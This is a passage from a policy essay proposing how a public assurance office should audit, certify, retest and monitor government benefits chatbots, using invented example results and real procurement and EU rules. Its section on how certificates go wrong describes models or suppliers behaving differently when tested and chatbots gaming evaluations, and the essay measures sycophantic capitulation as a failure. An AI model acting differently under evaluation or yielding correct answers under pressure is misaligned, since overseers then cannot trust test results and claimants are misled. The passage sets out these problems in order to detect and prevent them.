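An unqualified opinion means that the auditors gathered enough evidence and found no material problem. If there is a problem, their choice depends on its type and on how far it spreads:

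| | Confined to a part that readers can identify | Pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| **The auditors found a material failure** | Qualified | Adverse |
| **The auditors couldn't get enough evidence** | Qualified | Disclaimer |

A problem is pervasive if readers can't work around it because it affects too much of the subject or something too basic. Suppose the invented benefits assistant met every criterion in English but often gave wrong deadlines in Spanish. The office could issue an opinion qualified for Spanish, and English speakers could still rely on the rest. If the failures occurred throughout its answers, the office would issue an adverse opinion. If the supplier couldn't tell the examiners which version had answered their questions, they couldn't link the results to any known system, and the office would have to issue a disclaimer.

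The office should publish its finding in every case. It should let an agency call a system "certified" only after an unqualified or qualified opinion, and a qualified opinion should always appear with its exceptions.

### How many answers are enough

Suppose the office allows at most 10% of a chatbot's answers to be wrong. Version B gave 760 answers, and 60 of them (7.9%) were wrong. That is below the limit, but the office has to judge all the answers B will give, and another 760 answers would have produced a slightly different figure.

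The Wilson interval, named after the statistician Edwin Wilson, is the range of true error rates that are compatible with a sample. A true rate *w* belongs in the 95% interval if it satisfies this condition:

|*p* − *w*| ≤ 1.96 × √(*w*(1 − *w*)/*n*)

Here *p* is the error rate in the sample and *n* is the number of answers. For a true rate of 10% and 760 answers, the right-hand side is 2.13 percentage points. A chatbot that is wrong exactly 10% of the time could easily have an error rate from 7.87% to 12.13% on a test of this size. B's 7.89% is just inside that range, so the office can't rule out a true rate of 10%. The full interval runs from 6.2% to just over 10.0%.

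The test hasn't shown whether B meets the bar. With 59 wrong answers instead of 60, the interval would have ended just below 10% and B would have passed. Any fixed bar produces near misses like this, and the sensible response is to collect more evidence. If a second set of questions brings the total to 120 wrong answers in 1,520, the error rate is still 7.9%, but the interval narrows to 6.6–9.4%, so B meets the bar.

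The office has to plan for that second set before it sees the first result. A chatbot with a true error rate of exactly 10% has about a one in 40 chance of passing a single test by luck. If the examiners check after 760 answers and again after 1,520, its chance of passing at one of the two checks rises to about one in 24, and every further check raises it. Replacing 1.96 with 2.18 at both checks brings the chance back to about one in 40. B would still pass, because its interval would end at 9.5%.

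B's first test could have supported limited assurance, since nothing in it suggested an error rate above 10%, but not reasonable assurance that B meets the bar. Limited assurance might be enough for a chatbot that gives office opening hours, but not for one that tells people whether they can appeal.

Limited assurance can also sound stronger than it is. The office could reach the same conclusion after reading 20 answers and finding one wrong, even though the true error rate could be as high as 24%. The report should therefore give the number of answers read next to the conclusion.

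The interval accounts only for chance in the sampling. It doesn't correct for test questions that differ from what the public asks, or for examiners who grade too generously.

### Version B's results

Suppose B also meets the other limits on uncertainty, including the one on needless abstention. These are its results on the three matters that a truthfulness certificate covers (the bars are invented, like the results):

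| | Result | Bar | 95% interval | Bar met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that are wrong | 7.9% | At most 10% | 6.6–9.4% | Yes |
| Claims with proper support | 64% | At least 80% | 59–68% | No |
| Correct answers given up under pressure | 25% | At most 10% | 19–32% | No |

Neither failure is a near miss, even after allowing for the answers that would have changed without any pressure.

For public use, the opinion should be adverse. Under a qualified opinion, claimants would be expected to rely on the assistant except where its statements lack support or where they have steered it towards a mistake. Claimants can't apply those exceptions, because they don't know which statements lack support or when they are wrong about a rule themselves. Claimants who arrive with a false belief are most at risk, and B confirms that belief a quarter of the time on questions it would otherwise get right.

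Chatbot B still misses two of the three bars by a wide margin, even though it gets 92% of its answers right and most of its claims without proper links turned out to follow from the guidance. An agency could object that this result is harsh. B's strengths are good reasons to repair it, and possibly to use it while the repairs continue.

A caseworker who opens the guidance before relying on a claim can search for it when a link is missing, and should catch a false claim. The office could issue a qualified opinion for staff who work this way, on the condition that they check claims against the guidance. A problem is pervasive only if readers can't work around it, so B's problems aren't pervasive for these staff, even though B misses the same two thresholds whoever uses it.

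The office would need evidence that staff check the drafts. Several people at West Midlands Police could have looked up the football match that never took place, but nobody did. Examiners could plant errors in 100 draft replies and count how many the caseworkers catch. In the earlier sample, the guidance didn't support 35 of B's 400 claims, or about 9%. If caseworkers catch nine in ten of these, fewer than 1% of the claims that reach the public will be unsupported. If they catch only half, the figure will be over 4%, and the office should probably issue an adverse opinion for staff use too. Some of the planted errors should agree with what the caseworker already thinks, because people are less likely to check an answer they expected.

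### Why an average would hide this

To average the three results, the office would first have to convert them so that higher is better. B then scores 92% for right answers, 64% for support and 75% for holding firm, an average of 77%. That looks respectable, but it doesn't show that B has trouble with citations and with users who push back. The three bars average 87%, so B would fail on this measure. But a chatbot that scored 99%, 64% and 99% would average just over 87% and pass, even though more than a third of its claims lacked proper support.

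Including capability and compliance in the average makes the problem worse. Suppose B's capability score is 87.5% and its agency has done none of the compliance paperwork. The average of all five scores is 64%. If the agency then completes the paperwork, the average rises to 84%, although B's answers have not changed.

The office should therefore apply each bar separately and let nothing compensate for a missed one. This gives a good system more chances to fail by bad luck. If it has a 90% chance of passing each of three independent tests, it has only a 73% chance of passing all three. Larger samples would reduce this risk, and so would a planned second test on any matter where the interval crosses the bar.

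The office should also publish the error rates, not just whether a system passed. Papakonstantinou and colleagues warn that organisations can treat a regulatory minimum as a target and stop improving once they reach it. If 9% and 2% error rates both pass, a certificate that records only the pass gives a supplier no credit for moving from one to the other.

### What the certificate must name

B's two opinions apply to the same software, so a certificate that named only the software would be useless. A finding should cover only what its written record names, as Kalkar and colleagues propose, and not the developer, the brand or the whole family of models. For staff use of version B, the record might look like this:

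| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| **Opinion** | Qualified, with reasonable assurance |
| **System version** | Benefits assistant, version B, with the exact releases of the model and the search software |
| **Settings** | The standing instructions in force during the test, with a digital fingerprint |
| **Sources** | The agency's benefits guidance, as saved on the day of the test |
| **Users** | Caseworkers who have passed the exercise with planted errors |
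| **Permitted use** | Drafting replies about benefit rules, if the caseworker checks every claim against the guidance |
| **Exclusions** | Direct use by the public; decisions on individual claims; languages other than English; the effect of human ratings in training, because the developer withheld the records |
| **Results** | The three rates, with their intervals and sample sizes |
| **Expiry** | Twelve months after the test, or earlier if a change requires a new one |

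The fingerprint is a short code that software calculates from the text of the instructions. If anyone edits the text, the code changes, so an examiner can tell that the settings have changed without publishing them.

Kalkar and colleagues would also record who makes the final decision, which outside tools affect the results, and how each exclusion limits the conclusion. The last is easy to neglect. A caseworker may take "English only" for a technical detail, but would understand from "nobody has tested this assistant in Spanish" not to rely on it in Spanish.

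Suppliers may resist publishing so much. Papakonstantinou and colleagues point out that a company that documents its system's weaknesses helps critics, competitors and lawyers find them, a risk that companies avoid by disclosing little. Requiring the same entries from every supplier would reduce the disadvantage to candid ones.

### The agency's decision

The office's finding doesn't settle whether an agency should use the chatbot. An agency whose telephone staff are as unreliable as Canada's tax agents could fully accept an adverse opinion and still think claimants would be better off with the chatbot. The agency also has to consider costs, waiting times and the alternatives, which the office hasn't examined.

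If findings had no consequences, though, agencies could simply ignore them. A law or government-wide policy could link each opinion to a default:

| Opinion | What the agency may do |
|---|---|
| Unqualified | Use the system for the purpose on the certificate |
| Qualified | Use it only under the conditions on the certificate |
| Adverse | Not use it, unless the minister overrides the default |
| Disclaimer | Not launch it; if it is already running, supply the missing evidence within 30 days or treat the opinion as adverse |

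Only the minister responsible for the agency, or the agency's head in the United States, should be able to override the default. A minister has to answer to parliament, whereas the official who bought the system has a stake in it and a chief AI officer may have adoption targets.

The minister should publish the override before it takes effect, on the same page as the finding. It should give the minister's name, the reason, the expected number of users, the extra safeguards and an end date within 90 days. The chatbot should show a notice for as long as the override lasts. After a flood, for instance, a minister might decide that a flawed assistant is better than a phone line nobody can get through to, and could well be right. The minister can set aside the finding's consequence but can't edit the finding, so the public can still read what the office found.

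Britain already has a similar procedure for public spending. Under the Treasury's handbook *Managing Public Money*, a department's most senior official can ask the minister for a written direction if the official considers a proposal improper or poor value. If the minister gives the direction, the official carries out the proposal and the minister takes responsibility for the decision.

An American office in the legislative branch would need a different arrangement. In 1986 the Supreme Court struck down a provision that required the president to carry out budget cuts specified in a report by the head of GAO. A law that made the office's finding binding on agencies would probably be unconstitutional for the same reason. OMB could adopt the defaults as its own policy, but it could also drop them.

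### When to test again

A certificate applies to the system that the examiners tested, so the agency has to tell the office about changes. Four kinds should lead to a new test:

| Change | What the office should rerun |
|---|---|
| **New model** | All the tests |
| **New standing instructions** | The tests of uncertainty and pressure, plus a sample of citations |
| **New source collection or search software** | The evidence tests, and any question whose right response has changed |
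| **New user group** | Questions from that group, and the choice of opinion |

Changing a model's instructions can matter as much as changing the model. In Pulipaka and colleagues' tests, telling a model to put accuracy first greatly reduced sycophancy, so removing such an instruction could undo most of the gain. A new user group can also change the opinion, even if the software stays the same. For example, opening version B to the public would turn a qualified opinion into an adverse one.

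Agencies may edit their instructions every week, and the office can't repeat a full examination each time. For small edits, the agency could run the same 1,000 questions through the old and new versions and send the office the results. Most answers will be equally good or bad in both, so the examiners need to look only at those that changed. Suppose 30 went from right to wrong and 12 from wrong to right. If the edit had made no overall difference, a split this uneven would happen by chance less than one time in 100, so the office should then run its own test.

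Contracts have to supply the warning. GSA's final clause expressly covers chatbots, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. Legal 500 and FedScoop report these deadlines for telling the government:

| Event | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Material change, such as adding or replacing a language model | 30 calendar days beforehand |
| Material change that degrades performance or truthfulness | Within 7 calendar days |
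| The model's provider announces that it will retire the model | 5 business days after the provider's notice |
| The contractor learns of a material violation of the clause | Within 72 hours |

Thirty days should be enough for a planned change of model. Two people independently reading all 1,520 answers, at five minutes per answer, would need about 250 hours in total. Four examiners could do that in about two weeks, leaving time for the other tests. The seven-day deadline is weaker because the public may already be using the worse version, and a chatbot that gives 10,000 answers a day would give 70,000 in that week.

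The clause also leaves gaps. The contractor has to notify the contracting officer, who might not tell an assurance office. Because the notices come from the contractor, they may not cover a change the agency makes itself, such as adding a collection of documents or opening the chatbot to new users. The law that creates the office should therefore require both the contractor and the agency to notify the office. The clause does override a supplier's terms of service, as Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) explains, so a supplier can't use those terms to avoid the deadlines.

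The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, sets much longer periods. Under Article 44, a certificate can last up to five years for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, and up to four years for other listed high-risk uses, such as judging who is eligible for public benefits. An assessor can renew the certificate for up to the same period after re-examining the system. If the system is substantially modified before the certificate expires, Article 43 requires a new assessment.

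These certificates come from notified bodies, the assessors that EU countries designate. But for most uses on the list, including benefits, the provider assesses its own system and nobody issues a certificate. A chatbot that only explains the rules probably isn't high-risk under the Act. *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring* (Mökander, Axente and colleagues, 2021) studied the original proposal and called for stronger safeguards where providers check themselves. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028.

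Four years is far too long for a government chatbot's certificate to last. Benefit rates usually change every year, so a year is a reasonable maximum even if the software stays the same.

The Act's rule on withdrawal is a better model. A notified body that finds a system no longer meets the requirements must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate, unless the provider fixes the problem by a deadline the body sets. The body must give reasons, and there must be a way to appeal. An assurance office could suspend a certificate on the day it learns of an untested change, and withdraw it if the system fails a new test or if the agency hid the change. The agency should get weeks to regain a suspended certificate, not the year allowed for official statistics.

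### Watching between tests

Papakonstantinou and colleagues compare AI with aviation, where airlines must report incidents, and medicine, where regulators track the side effects of drugs already on sale. They find no general US requirement for organisations that deploy AI to monitor it in this way.

An office could start by reading 200 randomly chosen live answers a week, which takes about 17 hours. If version B's error rate in live use is also 7.9%, about 16 of the 200 will be wrong in a typical week. The office could investigate whenever it finds 28 or more errors. If the error rate stayed at 7.9%, that would happen by chance only once in several years. If the rate doubled, the office would have about a four in five chance of noticing in the first week.

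Smaller changes take longer to detect. If B's error rate rose to 11%, just above the bar, a single week's sample would set off the alarm only about one time in ten. But eight weeks of samples would contain 1,600 answers, enough to show clearly that B had become worse since the office certified it.

The office should also ask the chatbot the same few dozen questions every day through its public interface. If many of the answers change on the same morning and nobody has announced an update, the examiners should ask the agency what happened. This daily check would have revealed the change in America.gov's answer about the 2020 election.

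Finding the cause requires records. MeriTalk reports that when a system searches or takes other steps before it answers, GSA's clause requires it to provide an audit trail and a summary of the steps it records. The summary doesn't have to explain the model's internal reasoning and might not include the passages the search returned. The clause also excludes logs from its definition of the system's outputs, according to Mondaq, so an agency needs separate contract terms to obtain them.

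### How certificates go wrong

Developers can train a chatbot on questions the office has already published. A sign of this is a higher error rate on questions the developer couldn't have seen than on those it could. Suppose a chatbot gets 4% of 500 published questions wrong and 10% of 500 secret ones. Chance is very unlikely to explain that gap, but the secret questions might be harder. To rule this out, the examiners can write 1,000 questions at once, publish a random half and keep the rest for the next test. The office should base its opinion only on questions that nobody outside it has seen.

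An AI system may behave differently when it is being tested. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and pollute less during it. A supplier could similarly send the examiners' questions to a better model. Advanced models that detect a test may also behave differently without anyone intending it. Papakonstantinou and colleagues cite a warning from METR, which evaluates AI models, that testing a model's capabilities before release is no longer enough.

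If a chatbot's error rate is well above its test error rate on similar questions once it is live, it may be behaving differently when tested. To check, examiners can take real questions from the logs and ask them again from ordinary accounts, mixed in with public traffic. They should then confirm from the logs that the same version answered everyone. If the live answers are still worse, the office should trust them over the test. These checks would not catch a model that behaves well whenever it gets a certain kind of question, whoever asks, so the pressure test should use wording from real conversations where possible.

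An agency may display a certificate long after replacing the model. Anyone can spot this if the chatbot shows its version number and the office keeps a public register of certified versions. The certificate should lapse automatically when the chatbot's version no longer matches the certified one. A certificate can also become outdated without any change to the software, for example when new benefit rates take effect. The office should schedule a short retest for the week the new rates begin.

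A supplier may advertise a narrow certificate as a broad one. For example, version B's supplier might tell another agency, which wants a chatbot for the public, that its assistant is "certified truthful by the government", when the certificate covers only caseworkers who check the guidance. An advertisement that omits the users, the permitted use or the exceptions is a sign of this problem. The office should own the word "certified" as a legal mark and prescribe the sentence that suppliers may use, such as "certified, with exceptions, for caseworkers who check every claim". It should also require a link to the register and be able to withdraw the mark from a supplier that misuses it.

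Buyers also have a stake in this. Papakonstantinou and colleagues use the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons", in which buyers who can't tell good products from bad ones discount every seller's claims equally. If suppliers could present a certificate for use by caseworkers as if it covered use by the public, agencies would learn to ignore certificates, including those a supplier had earned.
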